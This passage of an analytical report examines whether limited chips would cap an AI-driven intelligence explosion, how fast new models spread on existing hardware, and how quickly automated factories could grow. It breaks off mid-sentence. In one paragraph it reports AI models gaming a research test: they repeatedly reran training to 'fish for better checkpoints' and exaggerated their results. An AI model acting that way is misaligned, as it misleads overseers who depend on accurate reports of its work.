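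Total spending has not slowed either. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP by the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But in June, Epoch expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion this year, and its cash flow after capital spending fell from a surplus of $18.2 billion in the year to June 2025 to a deficit of $7.6 billion a year later. Further growth will depend more on lenders, and Sunil reports that some of them have become less willing to finance data centres that may open late. Edelman and Ho's argument could therefore become more relevant as the projects get larger.

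It is too early to judge their forecast from compute growth. In the calculation above, the delayed path and the original trend are identical for the first year and only four months apart at the end of the second, in mid-2027. OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2025, faster than either path even after allowing for cheaper chips, but one fast year near the start is weak evidence about lead times at the trillion-dollar scale.

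The first real sign of a slowdown may come in 2028. Epoch's September 2026 analysis of power records includes three sites due that year, each with about half the power expected from the trend. The record has doubled every ten months, so these sites would be about ten months behind. The delayed path in the calculation is about a year behind by then, but the two figures measure different things, and Epoch regards its projections as "at most weak evidence" of a slowdown. Companies may prefer several medium-sized sites to one enormous one, especially where the grid is weak. The largest site also held only about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, so its growth could slow sharply without much effect on the total. A clear fall in the growth of all AI chip sales would be much stronger evidence, and Epoch's figures do not yet show one.

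## Can AI improve quickly without more chips?

AI can probably speed up software research somewhat on existing chips, but nobody knows whether the limit is twofold or hundredfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to between a third and a tenth each year. Even at the slower rate, a developer that bought no chips for a year would gain as much as if it had tripled its training compute, provided that its researchers could keep up this pace without more hardware.

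### What software research uses chips for

Developers use compute to run experiments, to train the models they release and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. In a typical experiment, they train a small model with a changed algorithm and compare it with one trained the old way. Experiments use most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training runs of released models took the other 10%.

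AI researchers may soon need a large share of compute too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it can't have been negligible by the end if OpenAI was willing to take the chips from other research.

Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run millions of AI researchers, based on the number of tokens its chips can generate. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models working on AI research tasks for up to eight hours produce about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. But these researchers would have to share the chips left over for experiments. If a company with 2,000 researchers added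 20 million AI researchers, each researcher's share would fall by a factor of 10,000.

### How a fixed stock of chips could cap the speed-up

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that researchers cannot tell which ideas work without testing them on chips. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, but once they were using the chips as well as possible, adding more researchers would achieve little.

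Economists often represent this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function:

*F* = [*γK*ᵖ + (1 − *γ*)*L*ᵖ]¹ᐟᵖ, where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *F* is the effective amount of research, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour, both human and artificial. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily labour can replace compute, and *p* is the exponent determined by *σ*. If we set today's *K* and *L* to 1, *F* is also 1, and later values of *F* give the speed-up compared with today.

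Suppose *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit. If *σ* is below 1, then *p* is negative, so *L*ᵖ shrinks towards zero and *F* approaches a cap of *γ*¹ᐟᵖ. With a compute weight (*γ*) of 0.5 and an elasticity (*σ*) of 0.5, *p* is −1 and the cap is 0.5⁻¹, or 2. With the same weight and an elasticity of about 0.83, *p* is −0.2 and the cap is 0.5⁻⁵, or 32. There is no cap if the elasticity is 1 or more.

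| Increase in research labour, with chips fixed | Speed-up if *σ* = 0.5 | Speed-up if *σ* ≈ 0.83 | Speed-up if *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No cap |

The caps also depend heavily on the compute weight. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the weight equals compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the other two-thirds, the cap of 32 would fall below 8, and the cap of 2 would fall to 1.5.

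Even a low cap on the speed-up would allow a lot of progress. If software now improves threefold a year, a twofold speed-up would make that ninefold a year, and a sixfold speed-up would make it about 700-fold, at least until discoveries became harder to find. The compute bottleneck would therefore protect a rival only if the cap were very low.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate the elasticity from the choices of four companies. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and all run to 2024. For each observation, they estimate staff numbers, pay, research compute and the price of renting chips.

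Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by giving each researcher far more compute, they could presumably use one in place of the other. Whitfill and Wu estimate that compute per researcher rises by 2.58% when pay goes up by 1% relative to the price of compute. This elasticity makes compute and labour strong substitutes and implies no cap on progress.

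The other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. As models grow, each experiment needs more compute. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding frontier-scale experiments would not speed up research.

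The near-zero result rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction does not matter if it stayed the same. But the assumption also means that every company had enough compute for the same number of frontier experiments every year, so they could not measure what happens when that number changes. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

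The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the data and method used. Using only the years since 2020 lowers it to 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include values below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. However, an elasticity of 0.89 with a compute weight of 0.5 would still put the cap at about 300 times, which is too high to matter in the early stages of an explosion.

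### The case for a high cap

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably would not stop such an explosion until its late stages. He was answering critics who relied on estimates from other industries of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace capital. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies that AI software progress could become at most five or six times faster without more compute. Economic estimates in general imply limits between about 2 and 100 times.

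Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher cap in AI research. The economic studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, because companies learn to reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

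The studies also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. Davidson finds it implausible that the speed-up is capped below tenfold, because unlimited researchers could design smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. These are informed guesses, but a survey of eight people about a hypothetical workforce is thin evidence for such an important number.

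Davidson also argues that companies need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But this doesn't help if researchers need experiments close to the frontier. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms also make the full training run more powerful, so an experiment close to the frontier still needs the same share of the chips.

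Davidson's best reply comes from the historical record. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that everyone combined could run has fallen over the past decade, yet software progress does not appear to have slowed. Companies hired many more researchers during those years, but if the elasticity were near zero, the extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. Either labour can replace frontier experiments to some extent, or researchers have become better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform. Both explanations support Davidson, as long as the measured progress came from software.

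He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which means the cap on research speed is at least 32 times today's if compute and labour have equal weight. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Forethought's 50% estimate was for a much less demanding outcome, in which the software loop sustains any acceleration on its own. At today's threefold to tenfold annual progress, a 100,000-fold gain would take five to ten years. Fitting it into one year would require research to run five to ten times faster on average, which a cap of 2 would rule out.

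### Do discoveries get harder too quickly?

A high cap is not enough for an explosion, because software research also gets harder as people find the easier improvements. Economists summarise this with the returns to research, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

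*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
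| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below it. Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's results would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress. A 1% increase in research labour speeds up software progress by 1.40%, while a 1% improvement in software slows it by 1.01% by making further discoveries harder. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

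The figure of 1.40 looks suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, even though some of them would duplicate each other's work. A value above 1 suggests that some of the gains attributed to researchers came from something else. Whitfill and Wu's model and Tadepalli's both cap the value at 1. With a value of 1 and the same ratio between the two effects, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast.

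### Gains measured while compute was growing

Compute is the most obvious possible bottleneck. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of *r*, the returns to software research, come from years when companies were also buying far more chips, which would make the research look more productive than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

The size of the correction depends on how much compute contributed. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of people publishing papers. Suppose that experimental compute grew as fast as this number, and that labour and compute contributed equally. If only labour grows in future, each doubling of it would achieve half as much as the estimate implies. The central value for language models would then fall from 1.89 to 0.95, just below the threshold for an explosion. This calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, which puts no cap on the speed of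 research, so an explosion could fail to happen even without a cap.

Some software improvements also work only because training runs have grown. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

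Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example to explain the danger. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but better algorithms help only up to the level the compute can support. With compute fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 would lift capability from 10 to 100. Better algorithms would then add nothing until the developer got more chips.

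They also suggest how AI could keep improving if the supply of chips stopped growing. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year. Without that growth, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in smaller runs, as many academic laboratories already do.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this problem makes an explosion less likely but guesses that the effect is small. He thinks AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. At the historical rate of four- to fivefold a year, compute grows by up to about 1.5-fold in a quarter. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new algorithm is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor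 in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If the advantage rose steadily between the two, a quarter's growth in compute would increase it by only about 5%.

Frequent measurements should therefore show the current rate of progress fairly accurately, but they are less informative about how long that rate would last without more chips. In the extreme example, each quarter's gains would look healthy until the algorithms reached the limit of what the chips could support, and then the gains would stop.

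### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to improve research for progress to accelerate without more compute or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than Opus 4.7.

Their calculation multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates if the result is above 1. They take the first, the returns to research, as about 1, because software quality and research inputs, including compute, have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 6.5% on a scale where one index point is a 2.7-fold increase. The third is how much one more index point increases research effort, which must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to accelerate.

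The actual figure seems to have been lower. The best Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit. Research would have had to become about nine times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. But the benefit per point appears to be rising, so an average over the past two years may understate the current figure.

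METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on making a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. If the two models are no more than about four index points apart, the gain on this task was more than 15% per point. However, speeding up a script is a narrow task with an easy measure of success. Research also depends on experiments, and the trial did not make more of them available.

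Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that these calculations combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do per chip. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks ever faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that humans must do. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and gets no additional AI labour.

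Capability seems to be improving fast enough, with estimated returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, but efficiency is only just above the threshold at 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded the threshold in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result probably favours an explosion too much, because the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. It also measures the growth of research inputs by staff numbers alone. If inputs including compute tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency returns would fall to about 0.84, below the threshold.

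### Can AI do the research yet?

All these models assume that AI can take over most or all of researchers' work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But AI may take over the easiest tasks first.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI, which asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 125 chips for a day. Epoch AI compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

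Both models also exaggerated their results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". More chips would probably have allowed more of these reruns, so the models mainly lacked good ideas and judgement in this test, rather than compute. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the published method in their training data but still failed to match it fully, so they also had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

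Running more copies of today's models may not solve this. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain.

In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. AI quickly picks all the apples within its reach, but the higher ones remain. One AI system wrote a program for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions, using a similar strategy but executing it better. People made a deeper change by inventing Muon, a training method that cut the training time of a small language model by 21%. If today's AI cannot come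 up with such ideas, a million more copies of it will contribute less than a million more human researchers would.

This objection applies to current models, and models are becoming more capable. Owen and Bye expect recent models to do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most tests cover narrow tasks with results that are easy to check, so they may miss the work that would delay full automation.

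### What would prove each side wrong

The most direct test would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of AI labour and experimental compute and measure how fast they improve their software. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but acknowledge it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

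Suppose a company gave its teams ten times as much AI labour, equal in quality to its human researchers, but no more chips. With equal weights on compute and labour, research would become 1.8 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, which caps the speedup at 2, and 3.2 times as fast if it were 1, which sets no cap. A result near 3 would show that sceptics who expect a cap of 2 are wrong, while a result below 2 would be strong evidence against Davidson's view. But an elasticity of 0.83, which caps the speedup at 32, would give 2.8, and a noisy experiment could easily confuse that with 3.2. To tell a cap of 32 from no cap, the company would need roughly a thousandfold increase in labour, and by then an intelligence explosion might already have started.

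Developers could check more easily whether their software gains depend on scale. They could use their newest algorithms to train models the size of those they built three years ago. If the algorithms helped small models as much as large ones, the worry that past gains depended on growing compute would mostly disappear. If they barely helped the small models, Davidson would have to accept that much of the measured progress came from more chips.

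Slower growth in compute would be a natural test of both views. If the largest developers' compute grew more slowly towards 2028 while AI took over more of their research, sceptics would expect software progress to slow too. They would be wrong if it continued at the same pace or accelerated.

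## How fast can a new AI system spread on chips that already exist?

A new AI system can reach most of its users without new chips, because it can run on the chips that ran its predecessor. The installed base, meaning the AI chips already made and running, limits how many copies can work at once. In many workplaces, however, people and procedures slow adoption more than chips do.

### From a finished model to its users

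Suppose a finished model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second could deliver to another data centre in 40 seconds. The developer would then load them into the chips' memory. According to Epoch AI, one of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips, has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The new model would fill less than 4% of that, so the rack could hold both the old and new models while the developer moved users over a few at a time.

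If the new model needs as much computation per token as the old one, the same chips can serve the same number of users. If it needs five times as much, they can serve only a fifth as many after a complete switch. The developer could then keep most users on the old model or move chips from research to serving users. A company that already uses half its compute to serve users could at most double that capacity by stopping all training and experiments, which would delay its next model.

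### How many copies a cluster can run

The following illustration uses round numbers for a cluster of 100,000 chips:

1. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cluster can do 10²⁰.
2. At 20% utilisation, it does 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second.
3. The model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes 4 × 10¹¹.
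4. Dividing 2 × 10¹⁹ by 4 × 10¹¹ gives 50 million tokens a second.
5. If each copy of the model produces 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run a million copies.

A copy that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, so a million copies would work as many hours as 4.2 million people with 40-hour weeks.

This is close to a best case, because it assumes that the chips only produce output. They also have to process the user's input, which can be far longer than the answer. An AI agent working on a large program may take in 128,000 tokens of code and notes to write 1,000 tokens. But much of that input stays the same from one step to the next, so the chips can store the results instead of repeating the work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) gives a reuse rate of over 95% for its test of coding agents. The table applies that rate to the illustration.

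| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Copies if the chips process all the input | Copies if they reuse 95% of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8,000 tokens | 110,000 | 710,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 38,000 | 440,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 8,000 | 140,000 |

Memory lowers these numbers further. To produce each token, a rack has to move the model's parameters from memory to the processors. It can share that work among hundreds of users by producing a token for each of them at the same time, but it must also move each user's stored context separately. For Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that context takes up about 280 megabytes per user at 8,500 tokens and roughly 4 gigabytes at 128,000.

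Epoch AI built a fuller model that includes these transfers and checked it against 111 test runs. Epoch estimates that the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of input, but 500 million with 128,000. That fortyfold drop is too large for agents, because Epoch's model leaves out the reuse of computation from earlier requests.

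Better software can also shorten the time a model takes to start answering when the input is long. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that when the input doubles in length, GPT-5.6 takes about four times as long to start answering, while two Claude 5 models take only about twice as long.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) provides another check by estimating how many agents the world could run on chips made from 2025 to 2027. With today's best models, the agents would supply the working hours of 140–700 million full-time employees, which implies about 33–167 million agents running nonstop. If sales of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, those three years would add the equivalent of roughly 130 million H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the illustration's ten copies per chip would give 1.3 billion copies. The illustration therefore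 overestimates the number of copies by a factor of roughly 8 to 40 for today's best models.

The estimate is not too high for models that are cheaper to run. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model. A developer can gain more copies by making its model smaller than by waiting several years for new chips, as long as the smaller model is good enough for the work.

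### Who has the chips

No single developer can use all the AI chips already installed. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of that capacity.

| User | Approximate compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
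| Anthropic | 1 million or more | At least 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | 12% |
| Meta's frontier AI laboratory | 1 million | 6% |
| Everyone else, and other uses at Google and Meta | 10 million | About 60% |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because Epoch AI had to guess how each company divides its chips. Google expects just over half of its AI compute in 2026 to go to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and businesses that use Google's own models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Smaller AI developers and programs for images, speech and biology use much of the rest.

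OpenAI would have about nine times as much compute if it took over every AI chip in the world. If all five developers expanded together, their compute could grow only 2.5-fold before there were no more chips to take over. In practice they would get less, because cloud companies have promised many of those chips to customers in long contracts.

A developer that is willing to pay can rent chips that another company already has running. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If Anthropic had the equivalent of 1 million at the end of 2025, that is nearly a third of its total. Anthropic could add this capacity without waiting for chips to be made, a data center to be built or a grid connection.

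A developer's models can also run on chips it doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which may add about 25% to the compute behind those models. Users don't need chips in their own country either. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but people elsewhere can use American models over the internet. Their access depends on the supplier's permission, which matters more to governments than to most companies.

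### The falling cost of the same ability

The same number of chips can provide a given ability to more people over time, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to provide it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year.

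OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions in January 2025, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times cheaper. Most abilities get cheaper more slowly. The cost of reaching a given score usually falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. It also falls faster for mathematics than for games.

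*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of how fast costs fell, ranging from 3-fold a year on one set of competition problems to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance. Costs are clearly falling, but a forecast that depends on a fall of exactly 13-fold would be unreliable.

Better chips account for only a small part of the 13-fold yearly fall in price. The performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (Epoch AI, 2026), which leaves a nearly ninefold yearly fall from other causes (13 ÷ 1.49). Some of these causes, such as smaller models and better ways of running them, let existing chips run more copies. But part of the fall may come from lower profit margins, which don't increase the number of copies. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Ninefold a year is therefore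 an upper estimate of the growth in how many people the same chips can serve.

Even so, the rate of efficiency improvement changes how long a chip shortage can keep people from a particular ability. Suppose ten times as many people want a new system as the chips can serve. If efficiency improved ninefold a year, the same chips could serve all of them at that level of ability after about a year. If it improved only threefold a year, they would wait about two years. By then many of them would want something better, so chips could still be short even though everyone had the original ability.

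### Rationing in 2026

AI companies already have to ration their services. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has cut how much customers can use at peak hours and offered them incentives to work at other times. This rationing is mild, since customers who can wait until the evening still get their work done. It also shows that the shortage is at peak hours. A company needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so moving some work to the night lets it serve more people with the same hardware.

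Most subscription prices have stayed the same, though companies have added more expensive plans, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month. If demand rises at a fixed price, a company has to limit use in some other way. Higher chip rents during 2026 are further evidence of scarcity. They are compatible with the falling cost of a given AI ability, because a chip-hour that costs 30% more can produce several times as much useful work.

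Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about 10-fold a year at current prices, while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure is less reliable because it comes partly from the total number of tokens that companies process, which does not distinguish a large model's tokens from a small one's.

A small number of heavy users cause much of the pressure on existing chips. Some of Apple's software engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7. That averages 58 tokens a second over 24 hours, slightly more than the output of one copy in the illustration running nonstop. Giving the world's roughly 30 million software engineers the same allowance would take about 3.5 million chips, or 35 clusters of 100,000.

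That is less than a quarter of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. But the illustration leaves out long inputs, and if these cut the chips' output to a fifth, the engineers would need all of that compute. Existing chips could therefore give every software engineer a capable assistant, but perhaps not a large model that works all day on long programs. Epoch AI expects companies to reserve the largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as programming, and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

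### When chips are not what people lack

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in its capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard AI as transformative. But more chips would not help a hospital that has not decided whether to trust an AI diagnosis. An organisation may also have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes before it can use a better model.

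Rules and public opinion can cause delays too. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They do not treat such obstacles as permanent. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

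Their essay argues for a view but does not measure how long organisations take to change. Programming suggests that this time varies greatly between occupations. A programmer can try an AI tool on one task, test the code at once and discard it if it fails. Coding agents spread fast enough to help cause the chip shortage, although only about 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day.

The quality of the models also limits how fast AI spreads, separately from chips and organisations. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A company that rejects AI for such a job may be judging it correctly rather than adapting too slowly.

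Organisational delays protect less against attackers, who need nobody's approval. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from fixes that had not yet reached users. The attack needed only existing chips, but stopping it meant installing an update on millions of computers.

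### Ideas that wait for experiments

When AI speeds up one part of a job and the next part changes little, unfinished work can build up between them, as some scientists report. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026) surveyed more than 600 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026).

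A growing backlog suggests that scientists produce ideas faster than they can test them. It does not mean that testing has slowed, and a laboratory with more ideas to choose from may pick better ones. The evidence also comes from scientists' own estimates in a study by Google, which sells AI to them. Codreanu and colleagues found a similar problem with checking AI's output, with scientists reporting substantial demand for ways to verify it.

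Records of how scientists use AI fit this picture. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic ChatGPT users and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall likewise reports that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

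If a project took six months of reading, planning and writing and eighteen months of experiments, AI that did all the desk work instantly would shorten it from twenty-four months to eighteen. To save more time, AI would have to run the experiments faster or make some of them unnecessary, as it might with trial wafers in a fab.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. It adds that this gap would give people a strong incentive, and more money, to speed up the physical work. For example, a laboratory with many promising drugs has more reason to buy testing equipment than one with few, but it still has to wait for that equipment.

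### Software that needs no equipment, and software that does

A chatbot spreads quickly because it uses chips already in data centres and the phones and computers people already own. Leading language models gained hundreds of millions of users soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Adoption can be even faster inside an AI company. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson, measures researchers' use by what it would cost at OpenAI's public prices. These researchers are an extreme case, since they understand the tools and work for the company that runs them, but they did not have to wait for new machines at their desks.

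AI that needs new equipment spreads only as fast as people make and install that equipment. If every new car were self-driving from tomorrow, cars lasted fifteen years, and owners replaced an equal number each year, half the cars on the road would be self-driving after seven and a half years. Manufacturers could shorten this by building more cars or fitting old ones with sensors, but each car would still need physical work. Once the equipment is in place, software improvements can spread as quickly as they do for any other software. A better driving program could reach every suitable car within days, and a better control program could improve the robots a factory already owns.

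## How fast could robots and automated factories multiply?

A fully automated economy could probably double its output every one to two years with today's production methods, although the first doubling would take about four years. These estimates come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, but that there is no other new technology. He argues that such an AI could also control robots, so the supply of workers would no longer limit production. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines could make more machines.

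### Machines that make machines

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

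Imagine an economy that contains only steelworks and machine shops, with free robots doing all the work:

- Machine shops use 40 cents' worth of steel for each dollar of machines they make.
- Steelworks need $2.50 of machinery for each dollar of steel they make in a year.
- Machine shops need $1 of machinery for each dollar of machines they make in a year.
- A tenth of all machinery wears out each year.

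To make $100 million of machines a year, the machine shops need $100 million of machinery and $40 million of steel. The steelworks need another $100 million of machinery to make that steel. So $200 million of machinery produces $100 million of new machines a year. Of those, $20 million replace worn-out machines, and the other $80 million increase the stock of machinery by 40% a year. If the economy keeps dividing its machinery evenly between the two industries, it doubles about every 1.7 years.

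The 40% in this example is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it for any number of industries. In modern notation, the calculation is:

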